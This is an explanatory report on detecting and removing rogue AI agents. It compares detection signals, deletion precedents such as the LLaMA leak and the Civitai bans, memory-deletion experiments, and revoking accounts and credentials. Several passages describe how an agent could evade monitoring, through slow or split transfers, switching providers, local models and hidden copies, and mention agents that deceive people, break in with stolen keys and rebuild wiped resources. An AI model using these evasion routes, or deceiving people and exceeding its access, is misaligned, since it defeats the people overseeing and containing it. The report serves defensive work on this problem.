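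The regular timing of OpenClaw's scheduled checks could be another clue, but an agent could easily change the interval. It could also split its work between providers so that none of them saw the whole pattern, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

The company hosting the agent's server may see frequent encrypted connections to a model provider, but thousands of ordinary applications make these too. If the agent uses banks or payment companies, they might notice unusual transactions.

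An agent that runs an open-weight model on hardware it controls makes no calls to a model provider. A cloud company might still notice heavy use of its rented GPUs, but it couldn't monitor a computer in someone's home. In that case, the only outside signs of the agent might be its emails, payments and attacks on other systems.

### Large transfers and stolen weights

Moving a large model is much easier to notice than moving a persona file. According to Futurism, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly said of Palisade's replication experiments that sending 100 gigabytes through a company network after every break-in would attract attention. He thought even moderate monitoring might make the agents' task much harder.

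Volume is a better signal on an office network than in a data centre, where backups, datasets and legitimate models can all be this large. If the traffic is encrypted, a network operator may know only the size, timing and destination of a transfer. A thief can also send the data slowly. Sending a terabyte over 90 days takes only about 1 megabit per second, less than many video streams. To detect that, the operator would have to add up traffic to each destination over several months, and the thief could respond by splitting the data between several destinations.

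The model could also be detected while it is running. A large model uses so much GPU memory that an unauthorised copy inside a laboratory could show up as unexplained memory use, computing work or electricity consumption. But researchers often start large, unusual jobs, which could hide the copy. If the thief rents GPUs elsewhere, the cloud company may see what looks like an ordinary paying customer. There seem to be no published error rates for this kind of monitoring.

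Any copy of bespoke weights outside the owner's authorised systems is suspect. Finding Qwen on an unfamiliar server is normal, but finding a laboratory's closed model there would suggest a leak or theft, even before anyone knew what the model was doing. The laboratory would first have to rule out an authorised cloud partner or a forgotten test machine.

This comparison requires information about weights that the laboratory wants to keep secret. The laboratory could share a fingerprint of them with a trusted hosting company instead of the full weights. The fingerprints Bin Adil and Aamir use are about 1.5 megabytes and contain only samples and statistics. The hosting company would still need access to the suspect's weights, which could be on a customer's encrypted disk.

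The error rates mentioned for each signal come from tests on ordinary or deliberately backdoored models, not from searches for rogue agents.

| Signal | Who could observe it | False-alarm problem | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash of a weight or adapter file | Repositories, hosting companies, investigators with the file | Almost none for the file itself, but a popular base model is usually harmless | Any re-saving that changes a byte defeats it |
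| Relationship between two models' weights | Anyone with access to both | Very low in tests, but most relatives of a public model are harmless | Can't detect learning from outputs; heavy changes can hide a relationship |
| Similarity between models' answers | Anyone who can question both | 5–10% of matches were wrong in tests, and more with poor controls | Missed 10–20% of relatives and assumes no evasion |
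| Pattern in an adapter's weights | Repositories, investigators with the file | Near zero in small tests, but even a low rate matters across a large repository | Unfamiliar attacks, and adapters with no trigger |
| Difference between a tuned model and its base | Investigators with both models | Harmless tuning also leaves traces | Needs the right base; compression can hide small changes |
| Distinctive text in agent files | The operator, hosting companies with access, model providers | Quotations, backups and default templates | Rewording |
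| Integrity check on agent files | The operator or owner of the machine | Low for a locked persona, high for memory | Can't recognise a file that was hostile from the start |
| Pattern of model calls | Model providers and, in less detail, hosting companies | Many ordinary agents behave similarly | Switching providers, or running a model locally |
| Very large transfers | Network operators and hosting companies | Backups, datasets and legitimate model downloads | Slow, compressed or divided transfers |
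| Unexplained GPU use | Laboratories and cloud companies | Research jobs vary widely | Hardware that the observer doesn't control |
| Closed weights outside authorised systems | The owner, or a host with a fingerprint | Authorised partners and forgotten test copies | Someone must be able to inspect the suspect weights |

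## What does deleting each part achieve?

There seems to be no public record of anyone trying to delete every copy of a rogue agent, but companies have tried to remove ordinary AI files from the internet, such as model weights, adapters and harness source code. These attempts made the files harder to find but rarely destroyed every copy. How relevant they are to a rogue agent depends on the case. For example, a rogue agent's adapter may have fewer copies than a popular one because nobody except the agent may want to keep it.

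### Base weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so no single website could withdraw the files. Meta sent copyright notices to sites that helped people get them, but the notices didn't remove the copies people already had. In July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, that almost anyone could download.

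The company Runway deleted its main Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, in August 2024, when the model had been public for almost two years. Other users put copies on the same site. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) later reported that the model was being downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month. Many of these downloads were probably automated, but the model was clearly still easy to get. For many users, the main effect of the deletion was that programs pointing to the old address stopped working until someone changed the address.

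Both cases resemble a rogue agent running on a public model, since most people who hold the weights have nothing to do with the agent. Most of the harm from a successful deletion would also fall on them. Hawkins and colleagues examined 10,991 variants of Stable Diffusion and labelled 810 as made to imitate real people and 411 as made for sexual images, with 127 in both groups. About 90% had neither label. Some makers hide what a model is for, so the true share of harmless variants is probably lower, but removing the base model would still affect a lot of legitimate work.

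A model hub can delete a page, ban the account behind it and block anyone from uploading the same file again, but it has much less control over other hubs. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found 23,947 image models advertised for uses that hubs prohibit or restrict, and hubs themselves had copied about 41% of these from other sites. They recommend that hubs tell one another about removals and share the hashes of banned models, though hashes would catch only exact copies.

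Governments can put pressure on hubs or block them. China's government blocked Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. Chinese users can still get open-weight models from ModelScope, so blocking one hub doesn't make the models unavailable. A government could also ban possession of a model, but to enforce the ban it would have to find the copies on private computers. Hawkins and colleagues describe laws on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. These laws mostly cover the images or how people share them, and the researchers found few attempts to restrict the models that make deepfakes.

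### Adapters

The best-documented attempt to delete adapters targeted deepfake models on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models there tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. About 80% were LoRA adapters. In a closer study of 2,083 deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% imitated women.

404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers* reports that in April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai stopped paying for content that imitated real people and made it harder to find. In May, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the production of such images, "at least temporarily".

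According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Civitai had given uploaders a short period before it removed the models, and users on Discord had started saving the files by then. They gave the files names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for the person's name wouldn't find them. A separate website let people look up a deleted model by its old name, address or hash and linked to the new copy. Some users also shared a program that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

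The reporter found about one new copy for every ten deletions. Other deleted models may survive uncounted, because 404 Media included only copies on Hugging Face that it could trace through the archive site. The Celebrity models averaged 433 downloads each. If only one download in 100 left a lasting copy, the average model would still have about four copies. But downloads were uneven, so some of the less popular models may be gone.

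Two later studies found deleted image models still available through archives, but neither measured what share of deleted models survived. Wang and colleagues examined 8,318 image models listed by an archive site and found that 997 of them (12%) were gone from Civitai but still available through the archive. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) looked at sexual image models that 4chan users shared through an archive and found that the original site had deleted 63% of them at least once. Both studies started with models that were still available, so neither could count models that had completely disappeared. To measure how well deletion works, researchers would have to list the models before a ban and look for each one afterwards.

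Many of the archive's copies also depended on the same accounts. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its files to 942 Hugging Face repositories owned by only 424 accounts. Two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files. Hugging Face could remove a large share of these copies by closing a few hundred accounts, provided nobody had saved the files elsewhere. It might not notice the repositories on its own, because it relies heavily on user reports and about 80% of these repositories had no description or an empty one.

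A rogue agent's adapter might be the same kind of file as these adapters, which also work with base models that remain public. But deleting it may be easier than the Civitai case suggests. Hundreds of people helped save the deepfake models, and they had a warning. Investigators could try to remove a rogue agent's adapter from several sites at once without announcing it first. However, an agent with internet access could make hidden copies before anyone knew it was dangerous.

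Blocking an upload avoids some of these problems because it happens before other people can copy the file. Hawkins and colleagues report that Civitai blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and also removed about five to ten models a month. This is encouraging, though the figures don't show whether the blocked users found another site. Blocking a rogue agent's adapter would also be harder, because it might not look dangerous when someone uploads it.

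### Harnesses

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included a file of about 60 megabytes in a release of Claude Code, its coding agent. The file pointed to an archive of the harness's source code, with nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Within hours people had copied the code to GitHub. Trend Micro reports that Anthropic withdrew the faulty release and sent copyright notices to have the copies removed.

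GitHub then disabled more than 8,100 repositories, including the best-known copy of the code and every repository in its network of forks, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). AI News' *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the scale an accident. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* explains that the company later reduced its request to one repository and 96 forks.

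This shows how quickly a company can remove code from one large site when it owns the copyright, and how easily it can remove too much. Neither version of the request could affect copies on people's own computers. For most rogue agents, deleting the harness would be even less useful. OpenClaw's developers released its code to the public, so there is no leak to reverse, and the agent could switch to another harness. Deleting OpenClaw would mainly hurt its ordinary users.

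The Claude Code leak also didn't provide access to a model. Anthropic told Axios that the leak had exposed no customer data or credentials. Someone with the code could study or modify the harness, but it would do nothing without a model.

### Persona and memory files

Deleting a persona file does little if someone has published it or can remember roughly what it contained. Deleting a memory file can achieve more, because its contents are harder to replace. But an agent may store the same memory in several forms. It might save a conversation, write a summary of it and turn both into *embeddings* (lists of numbers that let the agent search by meaning). Deleting the conversation doesn't necessarily delete the summary or the embeddings.

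In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this by hiding random codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in an agent's past conversations. They stored the conversations either in full or as summaries of important facts. After deleting some of this material, they asked the agent for the codes, first directly, then indirectly, and finally with a fake developer command. The percentages below show how often a code could still be recovered.

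| Form of memory | What the researchers deleted | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversations | Nothing | 79% | 70% |
| Full conversations | The conversations | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries of key facts | Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| Summaries of key facts | Only the original conversations | 21% | 22% |
| Summaries of key facts | The codes in both the originals and the summaries | 0% | 0% |

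The loss of about 80% of the codes in the fourth row came almost entirely from summarising. Deleting the originals made no clear difference to the codes that the agent could still find. Removing the codes from the summaries worked whether the researchers rewrote the summaries, dropped the affected ones or replaced each code with a marker.

A rogue agent's plan might survive better than these codes did. A summary can easily leave out a random string, but it is supposed to keep the main point of a conversation, such as an intention to pursue a particular person. The experiment counted only exact copies of the codes, so it doesn't show how often an agent could recover a reworded fact. The deletion tests also covered only 50 sets of conversations and did not check for traces in embeddings or temporary caches.

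In the experiment, the researchers controlled the whole memory system and knew where to look. A rogue agent might have put its notes on another server or under an innocent-looking file name. Even if someone cleaned every working file, restoring a full backup would bring the old memories back. Investigators therefore need to find the backups as well, or at least make sure no system restores one automatically.

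Responders may also want to keep a copy of the memory file, since it can contain the names of victims or the locations of other copies of the agent. An encrypted copy on a disconnected drive is probably worth the small risk. Deleting everything immediately could make the rest of the agent harder to find.

### Bespoke weights

Deletion is most promising when only a few people or companies hold the weights. If a thief has three copies of a stolen model and investigators destroy all three, nobody else can download or quickly recreate the agent's model. The laboratory can keep its own copies in use, so its customers need not lose anything. Deleting a public base model, by contrast, would mostly destroy copies that belong to innocent people.

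It is hard to know that there were only three drives. Investigators can use a hash to show that a drive contains the weights, and can check that it has been wiped, but no test of one drive can show that another doesn't exist. A thief who wants a lighter sentence might hand over three drives and honestly believe they were the only ones, while a partner has a fourth.

Transfer records can reduce this uncertainty. If they cover every connection from the thief's server and show no transfer large enough to be the model, investigators have good evidence that no copy left over the network. That evidence is weaker if the thief controlled the records, the records have gaps, or someone could have carried a drive away. The situation can also change suddenly. Meta initially knew which researchers it had given the LLaMA weights to, but within about a week the weights had leaked and nobody could count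 the holders.

A laboratory can encrypt its stored weights and keep the key in separate hardware. A thief who takes only the encrypted file then cannot run the model. If the laboratory later erases every copy of the key, all encrypted copies of the weights become useless, including backups it has forgotten about. However, a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a thief could copy them at that point.

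Permanent deletion also removes evidence. If OpenAI erased the only key to its encrypted research model, nobody could rerun the model to find out how much its weights contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

### Cutting off what an agent needs

Deletion has to reach every copy, whereas closing an account can stop many copies at once. Suppose 20 copies of a text-based agent run on different servers but all pay for a model through the same two accounts. Investigators would have to find all 20 to delete them, but the model provider could stop them all by closing the two accounts, without knowing where any of them were.

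Cutting off an agent's access to its model stops it quickly, but its files would still exist, so it could start again with a new account or a different model. Deleting the files makes it harder to restart. It makes sense to do both, and to cut off access first so that the agent has less chance to make new copies while investigators look for the old ones.

Deleting a stolen password from one memory file leaves it in every other copy, but if the service changes the password, all the copies become useless, including those nobody has found. For example, replacing the old keys in Artifactory would probably have stopped OpenAI's agents from using them on 19 July, even if nobody had deleted the files. The service also has to cancel any new keys the agent created, or the agent can still use those to get in.

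Hosting companies can shut down a server, but only after someone finds it, and shutting it down doesn't affect copies elsewhere. Banks and card companies can stop payments. Civitai changed its rules under pressure from payment companies, although it also cited new laws. But Civitai is a legal business that needs ordinary payments. A rogue agent might use cryptocurrency, free hosting or a stranger's credit card, and a payment company can freeze only the card.

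Services that run models for other people are another place to intervene. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the prohibited or restricted image models in their study on two such services. An agent that needs an adapter but has no GPU would depend on a service like this, which could refuse to run that adapter and still offer the base model to everyone else.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that obstacles can substantially reduce harm even when they don't prevent it completely. It compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered requests and could suspend users. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's weights, and users could switch off its filter. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people without their consent, whereas versions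 of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making them. This supports keeping control of access, but access was not the only difference, because OpenAI had also removed sexual images from its training data.

If a model provider blocked every request containing OpenClaw's standard text, it would stop some rogue agents but also many legitimate users' personal assistants. Closing a single account or revoking a single key would disrupt other people much less, provided investigators have identified the right one.

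| Part | What deletion would probably achieve | What to cut off instead, or as well | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular base model | Almost nothing, since others hold copies | The agent's account with a model provider, or its rented GPUs | High if hubs remove the model; low if one account closes |
| Adapter | Less public access; complete removal is plausible only if few people have it | Services willing to load that adapter | Low if hubs remove only the exact file |
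| Bespoke weights | An end to agents that need them, if investigators find every outside copy | GPU rental and access to the laboratory's own copies | Low for a stolen copy; high if the laboratory withdraws the model |
| Common harness | Almost nothing | The agent's model account and server | High, because many ordinary agents use it |
| Persona file | Little if it is public or easy to rewrite | The agent's model account | Low for one file; higher if a provider blocks similar personas |
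| Memory file | The loss of contacts, plans and lessons, if summaries and backups go too | Automatic restoration of backups; accounts the memories mention | Low, unless the same file holds the owner's useful records |
| Credentials | Little while other copies exist | The credentials themselves, which the service can revoke | Usually a short interruption for the real owner |

### If someone can make the part again

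Deleting a single deepfake adapter probably achieves little, because someone can easily replace it. Hawkins and colleagues found that people could train one with about 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. *From Celebrities to Anyone* describes newer methods that work from a single photograph, so some people no longer need an adapter at all.

Replacing a whole collection takes longer. At 20 pictures and 15 minutes per model, retraining all 34,439 Celebrity models would require about 690,000 pictures and almost a year on one machine. If all 2,804 people who uploaded the originals shared the work, each would need about three hours, plus the time to collect the pictures. The time needed to replace the collection therefore depends largely on whether the original makers want to start again.

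The effect of deleting part of a rogue agent also depends on what that part contained. Someone can rewrite a persona or train a similar adapter, but that wouldn't recover the agent's memories. A new copy wouldn't know which people had believed its lies, where it had hidden money or which of its plans had failed. In Anthropic's experiments with Qwen, deleting earlier copies' notes would have made the next copy relearn the same lessons.

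Deleting lessons may help only briefly when they are easy to rediscover. OpenAI's agents, for example, replaced their first message board two days after OpenAI wiped it. But an agent can't work out a stolen password again just by being capable. Once the owner has changed the password and investigators have removed any other way in, the agent has to break in again or deceive someone else.

Computer viruses give some idea of what a temporary success might look like. In 2021, authorities from eight countries seized servers belonging to Emotet, a large malware operation, and made arrests. Emotet was spreading again within a year, but its operators had lost much of their network and had to rebuild it.
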